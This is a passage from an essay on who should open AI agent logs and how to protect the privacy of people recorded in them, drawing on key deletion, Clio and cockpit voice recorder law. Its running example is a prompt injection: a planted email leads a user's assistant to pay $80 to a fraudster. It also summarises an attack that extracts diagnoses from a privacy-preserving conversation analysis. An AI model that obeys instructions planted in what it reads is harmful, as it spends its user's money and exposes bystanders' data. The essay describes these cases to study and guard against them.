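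In *Agent Flight Recorder*, destroying the key to one logged email doesn't erase the email while the group's key survives, because the system can calculate the email's key again. To erase one entry from a group of 100, the company would have to save the other 99 keys separately and destroy the group's key. It would also have to destroy the master secret, because under the paper's formula anyone with that secret could recreate the group's key. Giving each session an independent, random key would make deletion much simpler.

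After the key to the text is destroyed, the metadata can still show that Dana's assistant contacted a clinic, and someone can still guess a short value from its plain hash. Destroying the key also doesn't affect copies elsewhere, such as the model provider's. *Agent Flight Recorder* doesn't claim that the method satisfies the GDPR. It says that depends on the jurisdiction, the company's retention policy and how easily the leftover metadata can be linked to a person.

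A company could also destroy a key to hide evidence. The chain would show that an entry had existed at a certain time, but not what it said, so a legal hold has to cover the keys as well as the log. Splitting the key helps, because Dana's representative and the investigator could still open the log if the deployer deleted its point. For the same reason, the deployer can't carry out a legitimate deletion alone, since at least two of the three parties have to destroy their points.

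### Recording who read the log

None of these tools stops an employee who is allowed to open the log from doing so for a bad reason, but an access record at least leaves a trace. A typical entry might read, "Reviewer 17 opened entries 4 and 5 of session 88213 at 10:12 on March 3, for complaint 208, approved by reviewer 6." This entry contains almost nothing about Dana's life, so the company can keep it much longer than her emails.

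The reviewer's own software shouldn't be the only thing writing the access record, for the same reason that an agent shouldn't be the only source for its own log. If the content is encrypted, the service that releases the keys is a good choice to write the record too, because nobody can read an entry without it. That service would also be an obvious target. Pustozerova and colleagues report that experts worried about attacks on the systems people use to report incidents, and the same concern applies to a store of keys. The access record therefore needs its own hash chain, with the newest hash held outside the company.

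An access record deters people only if someone checks it, and random checks are better at catching habitual snoops than people who look up one target. Suppose an auditor examines a random 5% of the times the log is opened and always recognises improper use. An employee who looks up 20 neighbours has a 64% chance of getting caught (1 − 0.95²⁰), while one who looks up a single former partner has a 5% chance.

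Notifying Dana whenever someone opens her log would help with the second case, because she would know she hadn't complained. The company might have to delay the notice during a police investigation. Her sister still wouldn't hear about it, and no record can show whether a reviewer with a valid reason photographed the screen.

### Finding patterns without showing individuals

Companies often want to know how people use an agent in general, which doesn't require anyone to read Dana's log. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study conversations with its Claude models.

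1. A model summarises each conversation under headings such as its topic, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. Software groups summaries with similar meanings.
3. The system drops any group with too few accounts or too few conversations.
4. A model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another check by a model removes descriptions that still contain private information.
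6. The system arranges the groups into broader categories for analysts to explore.

Tamkin and colleagues audited 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final groups. They estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations would cost about $49. Their system reconstructed the true mix of topics in almost 20,000 invented conversations with 94% accuracy.

The protection depends on company policy as well as the software. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. It used this version to find a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam. Both versions also need the underlying conversations, so Clio doesn't reduce what a thief or a court could obtain.

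Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to outside researchers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies by researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, each covering about 250,000 conversations. METR's study used Claude Code sessions, so the method already works on agents as well as chatbots. The researchers saw only totals and descriptions of groups of conversations.

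Anthropic also gave the results to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to try to identify someone. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the specialists couldn't identify any user, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially. The appendix explains how totals can reveal a group that the system has hidden. If 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium, the remaining conversation must show high.

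Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested Clio more harshly in *CLIOPATRA*. They ran their own copy of Clio on public conversations mixed with invented medical ones, and set the minimum group size at 50. Their simulated attacker knew a target's age, gender and five symptoms, and planted conversations designed to draw out the diagnosis. With Claude models running the system, the attack revealed the diagnosis for 26% of targets in a set of 1,000 conversations, 8% in 10,000 and 2% in 100,000. Every diagnosis it produced was right. The researchers left Clio's final privacy check out of these runs, but tested it separately and found it unreliable.

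Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because the attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing when a study was sampling them, and then get past human reviewers. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the Imperial audit didn't test this kind of attacker, and that opening the system to more researchers gives more people a motive and inside knowledge. The risk to any one user in a large study is probably small, but Clio's protections have no mathematical guarantee, and 2% of a large number of patients would still be many people.

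Clio couldn't explain what happened to Dana, even if its privacy were perfect. Tamkin and colleagues say it isn't useful for rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Her session would disappear into a large group with a title like "book medical appointments", or the system would drop it as too unusual. If the same fake clinic had tricked hundreds of people, a suspicious group might appear, and the company would know it had a problem. It still wouldn't know which email contained the instruction or why the agent followed it. Anthropic notes that even mistakes in the groups are hard to catch, because the researchers can't read the conversations behind them. To find the cause, somebody would have to open individual logs.

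## Who should decide when a log is opened?

Anyone who opens Dana's log to trace a fraud could also read her sister's medical history, so somebody needs the power to refuse a request to open the log, or to decide which entries stay closed. That could be Dana, the company that supplies her assistant, a judge or an independent investigator.

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) propose that nobody should see more records, or more detail in each, than they need for a legitimate purpose. Any decision-maker could apply this standard. Some readers need only totals, and others can work with records that don't identify the user. If an investigation concerns a particular user, the investigator could get identifiable records by showing a "compelling need", by getting a third party's approval, or both. Chan and colleagues don't specify who the third party should be, and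 they offer their proposals as options for further study.

### The user

In the Driver Privacy Act, Congress gave car owners control of the data in their cars' event recorders, with a few exceptions. A similar rule for agents would let Dana decide when her log is opened. She has more to lose than the company if a stranger reads her inbox. She may also want to see things that the company would prefer to keep private. *Designing Loyalty* (Stanford HAI, 2026) warns that agents may put the interests of their developers and deployers ahead of their users'. If the assistant had recommended a clinic that paid the company for referrals, the company would be a poor judge of whether Dana should see the reasoning trace.

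Few users could make sense of a long log on their own. Chan and colleagues mention data trusts, in which users or representatives accountable to them decide how others may use the data. A representative who handled thousands of requests might also notice a pattern that Dana couldn't.

The main problem with letting users decide is that they sometimes have a motive to hide a log from the people they have harmed. Someone who told an assistant to harass a neighbour would be unlikely to agree to open the log. Even an honest user would be deciding for everyone else recorded in it.

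### Why is a log harder to own than a car's recorder data?

A car's recorder describes one vehicle, which usually has one obvious owner, but Dana's log mixes material from her, the developer, her sister, her manager and the clinic. If the clinic had its own scheduling agent, the log would also include that agent's messages. The agent might write that Thursday at nine is free because another patient has moved his brain scan. Dana's log would then hold a fact about a stranger's health, and the clinic's log would hold a copy of her reason for the visit.

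Giving each person the entries about them wouldn't work, because entry 5 covers the diagnosis, the sister's seizures and the manager's complaint in one passage. Requiring everyone's consent would often fail too. If Dana and the five other people in her log each independently agreed nine times out of ten, all six would agree only 53% of the time. If one person's consent were enough, the other five would have almost no protection.

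An agent's memory makes it even harder to decide who owns a log. Stanford HAI points out that agents retain context across sessions, tools and platforms, so a mention of the sister's seizures could appear months later in the log of a holiday booking. Asking what each person may do with each part of a log is more useful than asking who owns it. For example, Dana should be able to see what the assistant did in her name, but that shouldn't give her the right to publish everything it read.

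### The company that has to fix the fault

The company can usually act fastest. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have full documentation of their systems and know which tools they have connected. If an engineer reads the planted email on Monday, the company may be able to block it before it reaches other users on Tuesday. OpenAI's users can already include a conversation's ID when they report a problem, which lets the company find the matching log. This is sensible because the user starts the process and identifies a single conversation.

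But the company would also be investigating itself. Ezell and colleagues say that developers have poor incentives to share some findings, and that outsiders can't check analyses that stay inside the company. A company that might owe Dana $80 could decide her instruction was ambiguous. In a summary also called *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan warns that whoever collects this information could use it for excessive surveillance or sell it inappropriately.

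Companies need some log access, since nobody else can repair their systems. There is a much stronger objection to letting them decide alone whether anyone else may read the logs.

### A judge

A judge has no stake in the product and can force a company to hand over a log. Police usually need a warrant for the content of an agent's log, and the ACLU, a civil liberties group, supported a warrant requirement for car recorder data in *Mobley*. A judge could also let an injured person see three entries in an eleven-entry log and keep the rest closed.

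Courts are too slow and expensive for most agent failures. A service with ten incidents a day would have 3,650 a year, and many would involve losses smaller than a lawyer's hourly fee. Judges can also open many logs at once, as in the order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations.

### An independent investigator

Aviation has the best-developed example of an independent investigator. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents in the United States, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the rules and can penalise pilots. After a crash, the NTSB often takes the cockpit voice recorder, which holds some of the most sensitive evidence on the aircraft.

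FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) describes a recorder that runs whenever the aircraft has power and overwrites its oldest audio. A microphone, usually above and between the two pilots, picks up their conversation, warnings, engine noise and the clicks of switches. The recorder also saves radio calls and conversations with the cabin crew. Investigators can use the sounds to work out engine speed or when the landing gear came down, and the conversation to judge whether the crew were tired, distracted or unaware of a problem.

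#### From 30 minutes to 25 hours

The cockpit voice recorders first required in 1966 kept 30 minutes of audio. The requirement later rose to two hours, which still wasn't always enough. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew lined up to land on a taxiway in San Francisco and descended to 100 feet, passing over aircraft on the ground before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials understood how serious the incident was, the recorder had overwritten the audio. The NTSB still identified several safety problems, but had no direct evidence of how the crew had made their decisions.

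In October 2018 the NTSB recommended that cockpit voice recorders keep 25 hours of audio. It listed 14 events since 2003 in which a recorder had overwritten its audio, and by January 2024 it had investigated at least 14 more. Congress then required 25-hour recorders in airliners built after May 16, 2025, and gave operators until 2030 to fit them in older ones. The FAA's 2026 rule extends the requirement to smaller new aircraft that must carry a recorder. The NTSB could only recommend the change, so it lost evidence for years while it waited for others to act.

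Even with longer recordings, the recorder still has to be stopped in time. Godlewski (2026) reports in *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss* that the loss of the recording from Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 prompted the FAA to issue a safety alert in July 2026 about preserving cockpit audio.

#### The pilots' objections

Of the 114 comments the FAA received on its proposal, 37 raised privacy concerns. Five pilots' unions and associations worried about misuse, including release without permission. The Teamsters, which represents some pilots, said crews might talk less openly if employers could misinterpret what they said. That would be dangerous, because pilots depend on each other to speak up about mistakes. Others feared discipline, lawsuits or criminal charges, and pointed out that a 25-hour recording could include earlier flights unrelated to the accident.

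The FAA replied that its rules forbid it to use the recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences. It said it knew of no case in which it had misused a recording or released one without authorisation, and that the same protections apply however long the recording is. That is true, but the rules now have to protect more of what crews say. When a recorder kept 30 minutes, overwriting protected nearly everything a crew said in a day by erasing it.

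#### Limits on publication and lawsuits

Congress added special protection for cockpit recordings in 1982. Under section 1114 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, the NTSB may not publish the audio. It must publish any part of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident, either at a public hearing or when it releases most of its other factual reports. Staff who release information early or without permission can face discipline, according to the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigation* (2019).

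Under section 1154 of the same title of the U.S. Code, a party to a lawsuit can get the recording only if a judge has reviewed it privately and decided that the available transcript isn't enough for a fair trial and that the recording is necessary for one. The judge must then restrict its use to that case and to people who need it. If the recording becomes evidence, the court must seal it. Nobody may use the NTSB's report in a lawsuit for damages over the accident.

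#### Why the bargain works, and where it stops

In aviation, investigators get the whole cockpit recording, and in return the public is told only about the relevant parts. The investigators, who listen first, can't punish the crew, and the agency that can isn't allowed to use the recording for penalties. Several bodies also share the decision about access, with the NTSB handling investigations and a judge controlling access for lawsuits.

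Pilots may not find even this arrangement acceptable, since Congress imposed the 25-hour cockpit voice recorder over their unions' objections. The protection also has a large gap. After an investigation, the FAA returns any recorder it holds to the owner or operator, and it doesn't regulate what they do with the data. It told worried pilots to raise the matter with the companies that own the recorders. An employee has the same problem when her employer supplies her AI agent.

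*FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes an October FAA order that extends protection to certain safety information that industry groups share, to encourage them to report more. Ezell and colleagues say that uncertainty about legal liability can also discourage AI companies from reporting incidents fully.

### Does AI have an investigator like the NTSB?

For AI incidents, no existing body seems to have the NTSB's combination of legal power, independence and limits on use. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in thoroughly, but it is a private organisation that worked within a scope agreed with OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute is a public body, but it was investigating an incident in its own test, with Anthropic's cooperation. The EU's AI Office can order companies to retain data, but its job is to enforce the AI Act, so it is more like the FAA than the NTSB.

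American state laws mostly create a place to send reports. Sidhu and colleagues explain that California's developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and that New York has adopted the same definition of such incidents. The definition covers events such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, which are much more serious than an $80 fraud.

A new agency would have its own problems. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse incidents in depth, and that no dedicated, secure system exists for sharing such sensitive evidence. A government that wanted to watch people would also be tempted to use an agency that could open any company's logs. Chan and colleagues point out that agents may be easier to monitor than people, because much of their activity passes through a few deployers.

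Secrecy would protect users but make it harder for the public to judge the investigators' work. Ezell and colleagues suggest publishing part of the incident data or reporting regularly on trends. The NTSB's duty to publish relevant parts of a transcript is a good model. In Dana's case, an investigator could publish the planted instruction and the payment without mentioning her sister.

American transport law addresses a similar problem with medical records. If a Department of Transportation employee takes a drug test after an accident, the NTSB must keep confidential any laboratory record that reveals permitted medical use of a drug. It can use that record as evidence only if the employee's fitness is at issue and the record is necessary. Under that standard, a report on the theft of $80 would leave out Dana's suspected epilepsy.

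### Who gets access in three disputes?

The table applies each answer to three disputes. In the second, Dana's assistant has mistakenly cancelled the appointment of another patient, who has no log of his own.

| Who decides | The assistant pays $80 to a fraudster | The assistant cancels a stranger's appointment | An employer wants an employee's agent log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User | Dana gets the whole log, but may not understand it and can expose her sister | Dana can refuse, leaving the patient with nothing | The employee can refuse, but may fear for her job |
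| Company | Its engineers get the log, but may blame Dana to avoid a refund | Its engineers get the log, but have little reason to give the patient proof of their mistake | The employer supplied the agent, so it approves its own request |
| Judge | Dana gets what the judge orders, at a cost far above $80 | The patient gets the relevant entries, if he can find out whom to sue | The employer gets evidence about a specific allegation, perhaps too late to stop a leak |
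| Investigator | Investigators get the log, but would probably decline so small a case | Investigators can compare the clinic's and the company's logs, but may give the patient no evidence for a claim | Investigators get the log after a serious incident, but the employer can still read its own copy |

#### The misspent $80

Dana and the company can settle most cases like this themselves. She reports the payment, an engineer opens the log of that session, and she sees the entries the company based its answer on. If they disagree, a cheap independent reviewer would serve them better than a court. An investigator is worth involving when many people report the same clinic, since 300 identical thefts would total $24,000 and suggest a fault that the company had failed to fix.

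#### The cancelled appointment

The patient may not know that an agent cancelled his appointment. Chan and colleagues propose agent identifiers, which are codes attached to an agent's requests that show which agent made them. In their example, a regulator hears about an agent involved in financial scams, traces it through the identifier in its transactions, and asks the deployer to investigate or shut it down. The clinic could use an identifier to send the patient's complaint to the right company without learning what else was in Dana's log.

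He can't get the few log entries about the cancellation with an identifier alone. Chan and colleagues concede that people harmed by agents may lack the power to intervene, however much information exists. Without a right to an answer, he would depend on the goodwill of the company whose agent caused the problem.

This is the hardest case for user control. Dana has done nothing wrong, but she has no incentive to help and might worry that he will blame her. An investigator or judge would be much better placed to decide. The company could also release those few entries under a rule that doesn't require her consent.

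#### The employer's request

Who should decide depends on why the employer wants to open the log. If an employee's agent sent a client's file to the wrong address, her employer needs to know what it sent and to whom, perhaps within the hour. A manager who wants to see how often she asks the agent for help has no such need. The same log could serve both requests, so ownership of the account is a poor test of who should be able to open it.

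An employee's consent isn't a sufficient safeguard if she could lose a promotion by refusing. Somebody outside her line of management should approve access to the log's content. The employer could give that person one part of a split key, so that a manager couldn't simply ignore the approver's refusal.

### What could an access procedure include?

People who disagree about who should decide could still accept much of the same procedure. For the $80 payment, it might work like this.

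1. **Stated purpose.** The engineer writes down the complaint and the question: "Why did this session pay the wrong account?" She can't later use what she finds to assess Dana as a customer or to train a model.
2. **Narrow scope.** She starts with the payment and the email that named the account. She can ask for more only if those entries don't explain the error, much as a judge must first consider whether the cockpit transcript is enough.
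3. **Notice.** The company tells Dana before it opens the entries. It can tell her afterwards if waiting would let the fraud continue, or if a court has ordered a delay.
4. **Record of access.** The system logs each time someone opens the entries, and Dana can see that record.
5. **Penalties for misuse.** A curious engineer could lose her job, as NTSB staff can face discipline for leaks. The company should face a penalty too, or it will have little reason to look for misuse.

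The procedure would give users some control without letting them block every inquiry. It would also let companies repair faults quickly and give judges and investigators a clear record to check.

The sides would still disagree about what should happen if Dana refuses to have the log opened. Supporters of user control would want the company to seek an outside order. An engineer would reply that the same fault may be costing other people money in the meantime. One compromise is to preserve the log at once and open only the entries about the payment and its source, but that still overrides her refusal for the entries most likely to matter.

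They would also disagree about punishment. Pilots accept a microphone in the cockpit in exchange for protection from FAA penalties, and AI companies might share more if they had a similar promise. But pilots are individual employees, while an AI company is more like the airline or the aircraft's manufacturer. Users and bystanders have a better claim than the company to protection from what a log reveals about them. If a company could escape all penalties by handing over its logs, the people it had harmed might get only an explanation.

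Notifying bystanders is the most awkward part. Dana's sister has a strong claim to know that a stranger read about her seizures. But to tell her, the company would have to identify her and find her contact details, which means learning more about her than the engineer needed to know. Dana could tell her instead, if she were willing to explain how her sister's email ended up in the log.
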